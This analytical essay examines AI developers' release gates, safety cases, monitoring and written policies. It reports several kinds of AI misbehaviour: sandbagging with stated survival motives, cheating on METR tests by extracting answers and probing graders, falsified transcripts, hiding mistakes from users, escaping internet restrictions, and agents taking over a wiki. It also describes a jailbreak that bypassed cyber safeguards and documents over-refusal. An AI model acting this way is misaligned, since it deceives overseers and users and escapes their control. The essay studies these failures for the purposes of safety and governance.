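Outsiders also have little information about these tendencies. OpenAI staff knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, but the company didn't disclose it. According to The Standard, OpenAI said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The reporting rules had no category for unauthorised behaviour that fell short of a breach. OpenAI said it would write criteria for such cases, and in September it published a disclosure framework and six reports.

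The reports describe models that hid mistakes from users and left instructions for future versions of themselves. OpenAI warned that the reports cover single instances and don't show how often such behavior occurs. Developers would need to know that frequency to set a limit on a tendency, and rare failures are hard to measure.

### What OpenAI's repairs cover

OpenAI now reviews a model's safety before internal deployment and again before release, as the model gains wider access. In the research stage, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that internal deployment is riskier because employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems.

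These reviews close much of the gap between training and release. They alone would not have stopped the July attack, because the agents were still in the research stage and had no review to pass. Stopping that kind of incident requires a check before a risky job starts and a way to interrupt the job while it runs.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before large training runs. By November, it had applied the idea more widely. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, including evaluations. Under this rule, July's hacking test would have needed one. But a safety case written in June might not have been enough, because it could easily have assumed that the agents were isolated from each other. To avoid that assumption, its writers would have had to know what the other team had seen in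 May.

In August, OpenAI also began requiring monitors for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, it monitored most internal and external deployments, including every internal one that used tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful and expensive AI investigators.

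Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a monitored job needs, though OpenAI says the share varies a lot from job to job. A developer can save that computing power by not monitoring jobs that seem safe, which is how the hacking tests could go without full monitoring. A cut-off at Sol's level of capability has a similar weakness, since a less capable model can be more inclined to misbehave.

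On September 20, an OpenAI model in training got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. It should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, staff were confused about whether to stop it. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

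Detecting an attack therefore doesn't necessarily prevent it. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to run models for research.

People still have to make some of those decisions in time. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the job. The job could therefore keep running for about an hour after the monitors detect a problem. In July, more than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of the first message. A pause within an hour would have been fast enough to stop most of them from joining, but a quicker attack could be over by then.

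Faster responses also don't make a model less inclined to misbehave. Researchers warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Monitors depend on accurate records, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

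On November 30, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the first requirement would be evidence that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggested measuring general ability with perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other tests.

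A threshold for general ability could trigger a gate even if nobody had listed the specific danger in advance, which would help with untracked abilities such as persuasion. But the developer would still have to decide what to look for at the gate. If Heron persuades a lonely user to hand over his savings, a monitor may have access to the whole conversation, but it will probably miss the manipulation unless someone has set it to look for that.

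## What happens when tests cannot show whether a threshold has been crossed?

A safety gate requires a yes-or-no answer about whether a model is above the threshold, but tests rarely give one that clear. If Heron scores 70 in biology against a threshold of 75, its developer still has to ask whether better prompting would have added ten points, and whether the danger really starts at 75.

### Why the measurement is blurred

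A test score shows only that a model can do at least that much. OpenAI acknowledged this in July 2025 when it reported its tests of ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and operate a computer. Better prompts, extra training or longer runs might have brought out more capability. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low.

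Accidents can also lower a score. While SecureBio, a biosecurity group, was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed. The agent stopped carrying out long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below an older model's. Refusals can lower scores too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or held back on 30% of the questions in a test of practical biology knowledge, which made it look weaker than it was. OpenAI corrects for this by counting refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold.

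Testers call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. If one model scores 99%, a far more capable one might score the same. The test can still show that a weak model is below a threshold, but developers most need help judging strong models.

Some models also recognise that they are in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

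When tests cannot show whether a threshold has been crossed, good results are harder to interpret. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR took some comfort from this, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide it.

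Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to harm. OpenAI's simulated networks have no defenders and less clutter than real ones. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios on them, but none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. In biology, seven experts each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent. It performed about as well as a specialist on tasks that needed only knowledge, but gave wrong details that could set a partly trained attacker back by months.

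### How much a test result is worth

Suppose 20% of the models a developer tests are above a threshold, and the test gives the right answer 90% of the time whether a model is above or below. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| Test result | Really above | Really below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Negative | 20 | 720 | 740 |

A model with a positive result has a 180 in 260 chance of being above the threshold, or about 69%. Nearly a third of positive results are false because far more models are below the threshold than above it. A model with a negative result has a 20 in 740 chance of being above the threshold, or about 3%.

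That 3% rises as models improve, even if the test stays equally accurate. If half of the models are above the threshold, a model that tests negative still has a 10% chance of being above it, and if 80% are, the chance is 31%. Weak elicitation also makes a negative result less reassuring. If the test detects only 60% of the models above the threshold, the chance is 10% even when just 20% of models are above it.

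Errors accumulate when a model has to pass several gates. Suppose there are ten gates, and each wrongly fails 5% of safe models. If the errors are independent, a safe model's chance of passing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The developer therefore blocks about 40% of its safe models, even though each gate looks reasonable on its own.

Errors often have a common cause, such as a faulty grading program that every gate uses. If all ten gates wrongly fail the same 5% of safe models, the developer blocks only that 5%. If half of each gate's error comes from one shared fault and the rest is independent, the developer blocks about 25% of safe models.

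Shared errors are much worse when the model is dangerous. Suppose each of ten gates misses half of all dangerous models. If the misses are independent, fewer than one dangerous model in 1,000 gets through all ten. If every gate misses the same half, half get through, and nine of the gates add nothing. A model that recognises when it is being tested could cause this kind of shared error. A developer should therefore want gates that use different kinds of evidence, though such gates will probably block more safe models than ten versions of one biology test.

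The developer could also retest every model that fails a gate. With one independent retest per gate, the share of safe models blocked falls from 40% to about 2.5%. But a gate that misses 10% of dangerous models on a single test would miss 19% with a retest, because the dangerous models that fail the first test get a second chance to pass.

### Acting as if the model had crossed

A developer can also apply the stronger safeguards without waiting to learn whether the model has crossed the threshold. This is a precautionary classification, which means treating a model as above a threshold because tests can't show that it is below.

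The invented test shows roughly when this makes sense. If the developer adds safeguards to all 740 models with negative results, it protects 20 dangerous models and 720 safe ones, or 36 safe models for every dangerous one. That is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be more than 36 times as bad as adding them to a safe one. This is surely true for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but less obvious for one that might slightly increase online fraud.

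When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained that a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to weapons, and some outside red-teamers said it behaved unlike any model they had tested before. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time, but only for Opus 4, because Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, had not come close to the threshold.

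Anthropic released Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. A developer that insists on an answer before release will therefore wait longest for the models it has most reason to worry about. Anthropic could avoid the wait because it had started preparing after Claude Sonnet 3.7, expecting later models to come near the threshold. It also wanted practice at running the protections before they became essential, and reserved the right to remove them if Opus 4 proved not to need them.

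OpenAI made a similar decision for ChatGPT agent two months later. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its High threshold. But earlier models had been close to that threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it. A developer that compares each model only with the last one could miss this. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included refusals and systems that flagged suspicious requests for expert review.

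OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary rating in biology. In February 2026, it extended the approach to hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had set a pass mark on each of three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on known flaws in web applications, and the simulated networks. It considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High cyber ability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that it was High and treated it as High.

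OpenAI had rated the new model's predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High, but expected a model to reach that threshold soon. The two models performed equally well on the puzzles. On the web attacks, the new model scored 90% and the older one 87%, a difference of about three successes across 34 challenges with three attempts each. The improvement was much larger on the simulated networks, from 53% of scenarios to 80%. But OpenAI said the older model had lacked consistency, which the web test was meant to measure. If the web test decided the rating, the requirement for new safeguards depended on about three successes.

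A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the same cyber safeguards on a general-purpose model. In August, OpenAI again acted after finding that it "cannot rule out" a capability, this time at the Critical level for Astra.

### What caution costs

Some of the burden falls on legitimate users. OpenAI tested its automated monitor for dangerous cyber requests to GPT-5.3-Codex on deliberately difficult examples. Only 37% of the user prompts and 24% of the model responses it flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to catch. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more real threats, but the monitor still missed 22% of the dangerous prompts and 11% of the dangerous responses. It would probably do better on ordinary traffic. Security professionals who often need the riskier functions also have to verify their identity to keep access to them.

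Anthropic's classifiers likewise block some harmless requests and need extra computing power, which the company called "moderate". It limited this burden by having them detect only a narrow class of weapons-related information.

A precautionary rating protects people only as well as the safeguards it triggers. The UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex and found a single message that could bypass them. The message worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests when each request could be tried up to 200 times. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such messages are hard to find and that its monitoring could still catch people who used them.

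Rating models High as a precaution also makes the rating less informative. By February 2026, OpenAI had treated several successive models as High in biology, and an outsider couldn't tell from the rating alone whether any of them had the capability that the threshold describes. The developer has less reason to find out, since a positive result would change nothing until the next threshold. Precaution can therefore leave the developer poorly prepared for a threshold whose safeguards don't exist yet.

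Still, the case for caution in 2025 was strong. The harm could have been irreversible, the safeguards were ready, and the developer could relax them later. A developer that waits for proof that a model is dangerous may not get it until someone uses the model in an attack. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, praised OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent and held up the decision as an example for other developers.

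OpenAI did not apply the same caution to its own use of GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, it called its framework's rule on misalignment safeguards for internal use ambiguous and said it had meant the rule only for High-cyber models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It had no robust test for that ability and relied on substitutes. OpenAI had added safeguards for customers when it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, but it took a lack of evidence of autonomy as a reason not to require them for internal use. It did monitor internal use, but not in real time, and conceded that this would not have met its standard for a formal report on internal risks.

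### Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic had a harder measurement problem with AI R&D-4, a threshold in its policy at the time that a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them.

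Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for the next level of autonomy, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The model had saturated most of the automated tests, and lifearchitect (2026), in *Special edition*, quotes the system card as acknowledging that they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out that level. The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* notes that the model, using experimental supporting software, achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task with a threshold of 100. Staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%.

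Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five respondents initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after thinking it over. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

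METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with using the survey this way. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could do the job would have counted as evidence that it couldn't. Anthropic said in the survey's opening line that it would use the survey to rule the next safety level in or out, which might have influenced the answers. It also followed up only with people whose answers suggested more risk. Like the retests described above, this could correct false alarms but not false reassurance. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of them had never directly answered the question.

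METR also objected more broadly that a test for full automation could miss AI that greatly speeds up research without completely replacing researchers. For example, AI could run all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very unlikely. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use, during which no credible reports emerged that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. That is reasonable evidence for a review published later, but developers can't draw on months of public use when deciding whether to release a model.

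Anthropic took a partial precautionary approach to classifying Claude Opus 4.6, doing the written work required above the threshold while maintaining that the model was below it. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It had already tried the format in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4.

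The report on Opus 4.6 covers the risk that the model's own actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. It does not cover deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible" and published the report on February 10. Corrections listed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) show that the card was public by February 6, so outsiders received the report's fuller argument at least four days after the card.

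METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in March but thought several of the supporting claims needed more analysis or experiments. It would have been less confident without the weeks of public use since the launch. Its main disagreement, according to its summary of the review (2026), was about the tests of the model's behaviour. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened these tests, and noted that they had missed some minor misbehaviour. With a safety case, Anthropic no longer had to show that the model was unable to do the work. It had to show instead that the model was unlikely to cause harm, which is also difficult when models recognise tests.

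In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3. But he also thought its decision process was breaking down and wouldn't reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. METR's findings support his criticism of the process.

### One model, three scores

A developer can also get different answers from the same test by changing how it scores the results. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any other public model on the same testing software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it.

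METR calculated three estimates:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

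OpenAI doesn't define its self-improvement levels by time horizon, but suppose another developer set a threshold at 40 hours. The model would be below it under METR's usual scoring rule, but above it if the developer excluded the attempts that involved cheating or counted them as successes. Whoever chose the rule would in effect decide whether the model needed stronger safeguards, and could do so after seeing all three numbers.

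The right rule for scoring cheated tasks depends on what the developer wants to know. Customers want software that works, so a cheated task should count as a failure when the developer checks a capability floor. For a hacking threshold, finding and extracting hidden code is itself evidence of the dangerous ability. But a model that copies the answer to a long research task hasn't shown that it can do the research, so counting every cheat as a success can greatly overstate its ability. A developer should at least choose the rule before testing and also publish the results under the other rules.

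METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still believed the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement may well be right, but METR didn't base it on the test designed to measure the ability. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

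### The buffer Anthropic gave up

Anthropic originally dealt with uncertainty by setting a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the first alert and the danger point. If the buffer is reliable, a developer doesn't need to know exactly when a model crosses the threshold.

In October 2024, though, Anthropic reported that it had no technique for predicting the buffer with confidence. It had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied instead on observations and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but warned that it might later need numerical predictions.

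A buffer based on training also misses some improvements. As Bengio and colleagues describe, developers now get better results by letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. The same model can therefore become more capable without further training.

Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer from the second version of its policy. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late to improve elicitation. By 2025, it was relying on the rule it applied to Claude Opus 4 instead of a buffer. That rule put the burden of proof in the right place but gave no number for "sufficiently far."

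The current policy relies on written arguments and regular Risk Reports. Anthropic says it can't specify in detail beforehand which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Relying on arguments lets it use any informative evidence, including evidence that nobody had thought of when it wrote the policy. But judging whether an argument is "strong" is much harder than checking whether Anthropic kept to the old buffer. Outsiders could compare that buffer with what Anthropic did, and the company itself reported falling short of it.

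A model crosses Anthropic's current AI research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend points to further acceleration. Anthropic can act when it expects such a doubling, but if it waits to observe one, the acceleration will already have begun. METR recommended tracking earlier signs, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency and spending on inputs to AI research.

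## What changes when the criteria are written policy and not code?

Many software companies use policy as code, writing their everyday rules in a form that a computer can check and enforce. For example, a program might block an update until a second engineer has reviewed it. A computer could also check a numerical rule like Anthropic's old buffer, but not whether an argument for safety is "strong". AI developers mostly write their release criteria in prose and have people apply them, which changes what happens when two criteria conflict.

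| | Policy as code | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| How does anyone find a conflict? | A checker can search every combination of facts before a model exists | Someone compares the documents, or a launch gets stuck |
| What happens when it arises? | The program stops the model or lets it through, exactly as written | People interpret the rules, make an exception or don't notice |
| Who resolves it? | Whoever can change the code | Whoever can interpret the policy |
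| What record remains? | A log of every check, often without reasons | The reasons, if someone wrote them down |
| How does it fail? | It applies a bad rule reliably | People apply a good rule inconsistently, or stretch it |

Code doesn't always stop when its rules conflict. If one rule clears Heron at a score of 68 and another holds it back, the program may follow whichever rule comes last in the file. The advantage of code is that the developer can search for such conflicts in advance.

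People applying a written policy can deal with a conflict that nobody foresaw. When Astra neared OpenAI's Critical level, a program enforcing a strict reading of the Preparedness Framework would have halted all further development, including the smaller runs that OpenAI used to test its safeguards. OpenAI's staff instead paused only part of the work, though the same discretion could have let them pause nothing.

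Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the Responsible Scaling Officer make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". An officer can settle a conflict in minutes, but two officers might settle it differently. The second officer has no precedent to follow unless the first writes down a reason.

### Three rules that block every release

Suppose Heron's developer adopts three rules that all seem cautious:

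1. The developer may release a model only after approving it.
2. It may approve a model only after an outside test.
3. Outside testers may use only approved models.

Let R mean that the developer has released Heron, A that it has approved Heron, and T that outsiders have tested it. With "⇒" for "requires", the rules are:

R ⇒ A

A ⇒ T

T ⇒ A

These statements don't contradict each other. If Heron has been through testing, approval and release, all three are satisfied, so a check for contradictions finds nothing wrong. The problem is that the developer can't get there from the start, when A, T and R are all false:

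| Possible step | What it needs first | Is that true at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Test Heron | A | No |
| Approve Heron | T | No |
| Release Heron | A | No |

The developer can't take any of the three steps, so it stays in the first of the eight possible combinations of the three yes-or-no facts. Changing the order of the steps wouldn't help, because testing and approval each require the other to happen first.

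If software enforces these rules, Heron stays blocked until someone edits the code, whereas people enforcing them would probably give the testers access the same day. That would solve the problem but leave open which version of Heron the testers may use, for how long, and whether they may connect it to the internet.

### What the exemption has to say

The obvious fix, letting the safety lead mark Heron as "approved for testing", is dangerous because the first rule depends only on whether Heron is approved. Once somebody records an approval of any kind, the rules also permit a release, even though no outsider has tested the model. People who attended the meeting would know that the approval was only for testing, but a new employee looking at a column headed "Approved?" wouldn't, and a program would treat it like any other approval.

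It is safer to create a separate fact, E, meaning that the developer has cleared Heron for outside testing, and to change only the third rule:

T ⇒ A or E

The developer can now clear Heron, have it tested, approve it and release it, in that order. Clearance must not depend on approval or on the outside test, or the rules would be circular again. It also can't replace either of them, because the first two rules don't mention it. A checker would find that the developer can reach five of the 16 combinations of the four facts. Heron is released in only one of those five, and outsiders have already tested it in that case.

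The person who grants the exemption also has to limit it. The exemption should name the exact version of Heron, the testers, the purpose and an end date, and say who granted it and why. It should also set conditions for the test environment, such as those Anthropic introduced after its models broke into three organisations during tests. If the developer retrains Heron, the new version needs a new clearance.

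The exemption exposes a flaw in the second rule, which requires Heron to be tested but not to pass. A program that approves every tested model would approve Heron even after a disastrous result. A person would almost certainly notice, but the developer should still write "passed" and add a rule for a model that fails.

Anthropic wrote a similar exemption into its policy in October 2024. Systems open to the general public still had to pass intensive red-teaming, but internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted users required a combination of access controls and monitoring instead. Anthropic planned to vet outside partners for trustworthiness and for the benefits of their work, and described this vetting as a "compensating control" for weaker safeguards.

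### What a computer can check

A checker finds the problem in the three rules by starting with no facts true, following every permitted step and listing the outcomes. It can also find contradictions and cases the rules don't address. These checks cover a good part of the seven consistency tests.

The search always finishes if the rules use a limited number of yes-or-no facts and score bands. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a limit on automatic checking, but the theorem is about arbitrary programs that may run forever, so it doesn't apply to a short list of release rules.

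A rule can pass a formal check because its condition never arises. Suppose the developer uses the checker to confirm that every released model has been tested. Under the original three rules, this check passes because the developer never releases any model. The statement is vacuously true, since "if X, then Y" can't be false while X is false. A deadlocked process therefore passes every check that sets a condition on released models.

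Anthropic's current policy may contain a real example. It requires outside review of a Risk Report that leaves out important information and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses Anthropic's AI research threshold. On November 10, 2026, the company declared that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that in a system card dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

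Both statements can be true. But on a literal reading, Anthropic could meet the threshold before it has a "highly capable" model, and then nothing would trigger the mandatory review. A program would find no such model and skip the review. A sensible officer would probably read the rule more broadly, and METR reviewed part of the August report without waiting for this condition.

### Gates that can fail

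*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, July 2026) shows how far automatic checking can go. It describes Antahkarana, open software that Soni built for running AI agents that can improve themselves. Soni writes automated tests for each new feature before writing the feature, which can ship only if it passes them without breaking any earlier test.

Some rules must hold through every release. The central one is that no agent may act on the outside world without a single-use permission from a control program that has checked the proposed action. Soni modelled this permission system as a small state machine and used a checker to examine all 291 reachable states. The checker found no state in which an action got through without permission.

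Soni then broke the model on purpose to confirm that the checker could find faults. The checker found a four-step route around the control program in one broken version, a five-step route to reusing a permission in another, and an eight-step route in a third that let an agent keep acting after a supervisor had stopped it. The checker's tests would fail if a later change made it miss these faults.

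Testing the checker on deliberately broken versions of the rules wouldn't expose Heron's deadlock. If the developer removed the first rule, the checker would correctly report that the company could release Heron untested. That shows the checker works, but the original rules would still pass only because nothing can happen under them. The developer also has to check whether a safe model can be released at all.

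Over six further releases, Soni's test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. Soni reports that the original six safety rules held throughout, but the description of the exhaustive check includes only three of them. The check covers only a small model of the software and omits the learned component that scores how risky an action is. Soni both built and graded the software, and plans for outside scrutiny were still unfinished when the paper appeared.

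In one experiment with a small language model, the gate accepted a change that raised the model's accuracy from 20% to 70% and rejected one that only made it more confident. The gate could do this because the software could compare the model's answers with verified ones. There are no equivalent verified answers for whether Heron could help someone start a pandemic.

We can therefore learn little from Soni's gates about whether a frontier model is safe to release. For Heron, the part Soni left out of the proof would be the whole capability assessment. But developers could copy the habit of setting the pass mark before running the test. OpenAI didn't do this publicly for Astra.

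### What no checker can settle

"Significantly help" is clear at the extremes. A model that only repeats a school textbook doesn't significantly help someone build a biological weapon, and one that coaches a novice through every step does. A model that saves a biology student two weeks of reading is somewhere in between.

A written rule can be clear in some cases and uncertain in others, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example, a ban on vehicles in a park, clearly applies to a car, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart argued that better drafting can't remove all of this uncertainty, because lawmakers can't foresee every case. If they fix a word's meaning too rigidly, they decide future cases before they know what is at stake.

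A programmer can turn "significantly help" into code in two ways. The program can have someone enter yes or no, but then a person still makes the judgement. Or it can use a test score, such as 75 in biology, which a computer can check but which measures something different. "Sufficiently minimize" has the same problem. A computer can count how many harmful requests a model refused in a test, but a person has to decide whether that is enough.

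Even rules that look precise leave programmers with choices. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate a speed limit. Each worked alone with data from the same drive of about an hour. Some programs issued no tickets, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. A minute of speeding could count as one offence or dozens, depending on how the programmer counted. One group received a specification that lawyers had reviewed, and its results still differed, though by less.

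Louis Kaplow, a legal economist, compared the costs of precise and open-ended laws in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers decide most of what a rule, such as a speed limit, requires in advance, while courts decide much of what a standard, such as "drive safely", requires after people have acted. Rules are expensive to write but cheap to apply, so they make most sense for situations that come up often. For rare and varied situations, it may be cheaper to judge each case as it arises.

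By this reasoning, a developer should write precise rules for routine matters, such as how often to test and whether a sandbox has internet access. It should use a standard to decide whether a new kind of model poses a catastrophic risk, since it will make that decision only a few times a year and on different evidence each time.

But Kaplow's argument assumes that someone like a judge will apply the standard. At an AI company, employees decide what "sufficiently minimize" means, and their employer wants to release the model. A vague standard therefore gives them more room for wishful thinking than it would give a court.

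### How Anthropic's wording held up

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported a few cases in which it had fallen short of "the full letter" of the requirements. Two of them show how people and code would apply requirements differently.

The first was the round of tests that finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the policy had defined the interval ambiguously and that the extra time had produced better tests. An automated check would have flagged the delay immediately, but it couldn't have determined whether better elicitation justified it.

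The second concerned placeholder tasks that the policy listed for testing how well a model could work on its own. Staff replaced them with tasks they considered a better measure of the same benchmark, work that takes an expert two to eight hours. On one reading of the policy, Anthropic should have amended the document first. A program with a fixed list would have rejected the new tasks, even if they were better. A program that accepted any task of the right length would have let staff replace good tasks with bad ones.

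Anthropic found that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better compliance tracking. Software could easily do much of that tracking, even under a flexible policy.

The wording of the AI research threshold has caused more trouble. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast, or that researchers had become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the pace of improvement.

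The two readings can give opposite answers. METR spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These estimates were informal, but they were so far above two that the productivity reading would have put Anthropic well past the threshold. METR estimated that capabilities had improved at only 1.9 times the earlier pace since October 2025.

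Even the word "double" needed a footnote. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, then double the pace means an 81-fold increase, the equivalent of two normal years. Someone coding the rule from the word "double" alone might have multiplied nine by two and used 18 instead.

In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic also decided that AI doesn't meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year and would have slowed to 4 without AI's help, but AI keeps the pace at 9. Progress is more than twice as fast as it would have been, but this doesn't count because it is still slower than before. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and the pace may stay level if other factors keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up.

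The threshold is now crossed in this way only if Anthropic observes or expects a pace at least double both comparisons, which would be 20 points a year in the example. Anthropic admitted in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Even under the new wording, experts disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed" for that date. In November, Ajeya Cotra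 of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

A program that required a measured factor of two would have returned "no" at both 1.97 and 1.9. A program that used the upper end of the 95% confidence interval would have returned "yes" for METR's 1.9, because that interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Writing the rule as code would have forced Anthropic to choose between the measured value and the upper end in advance, but it wouldn't have shown which was right.

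### Better judgement or a weaker promise?

Anthropic's best argument for flexible wording is that its precise rules sometimes made its tests worse. It found that the three-month testing schedule pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. The first policy also required staff to use 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation, and Anthropic later found that such specific methods can go out of date. Its most accurate tests changed so often that it no longer thought advance board approval was practical.

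A company may also break a promise that is too rigid. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

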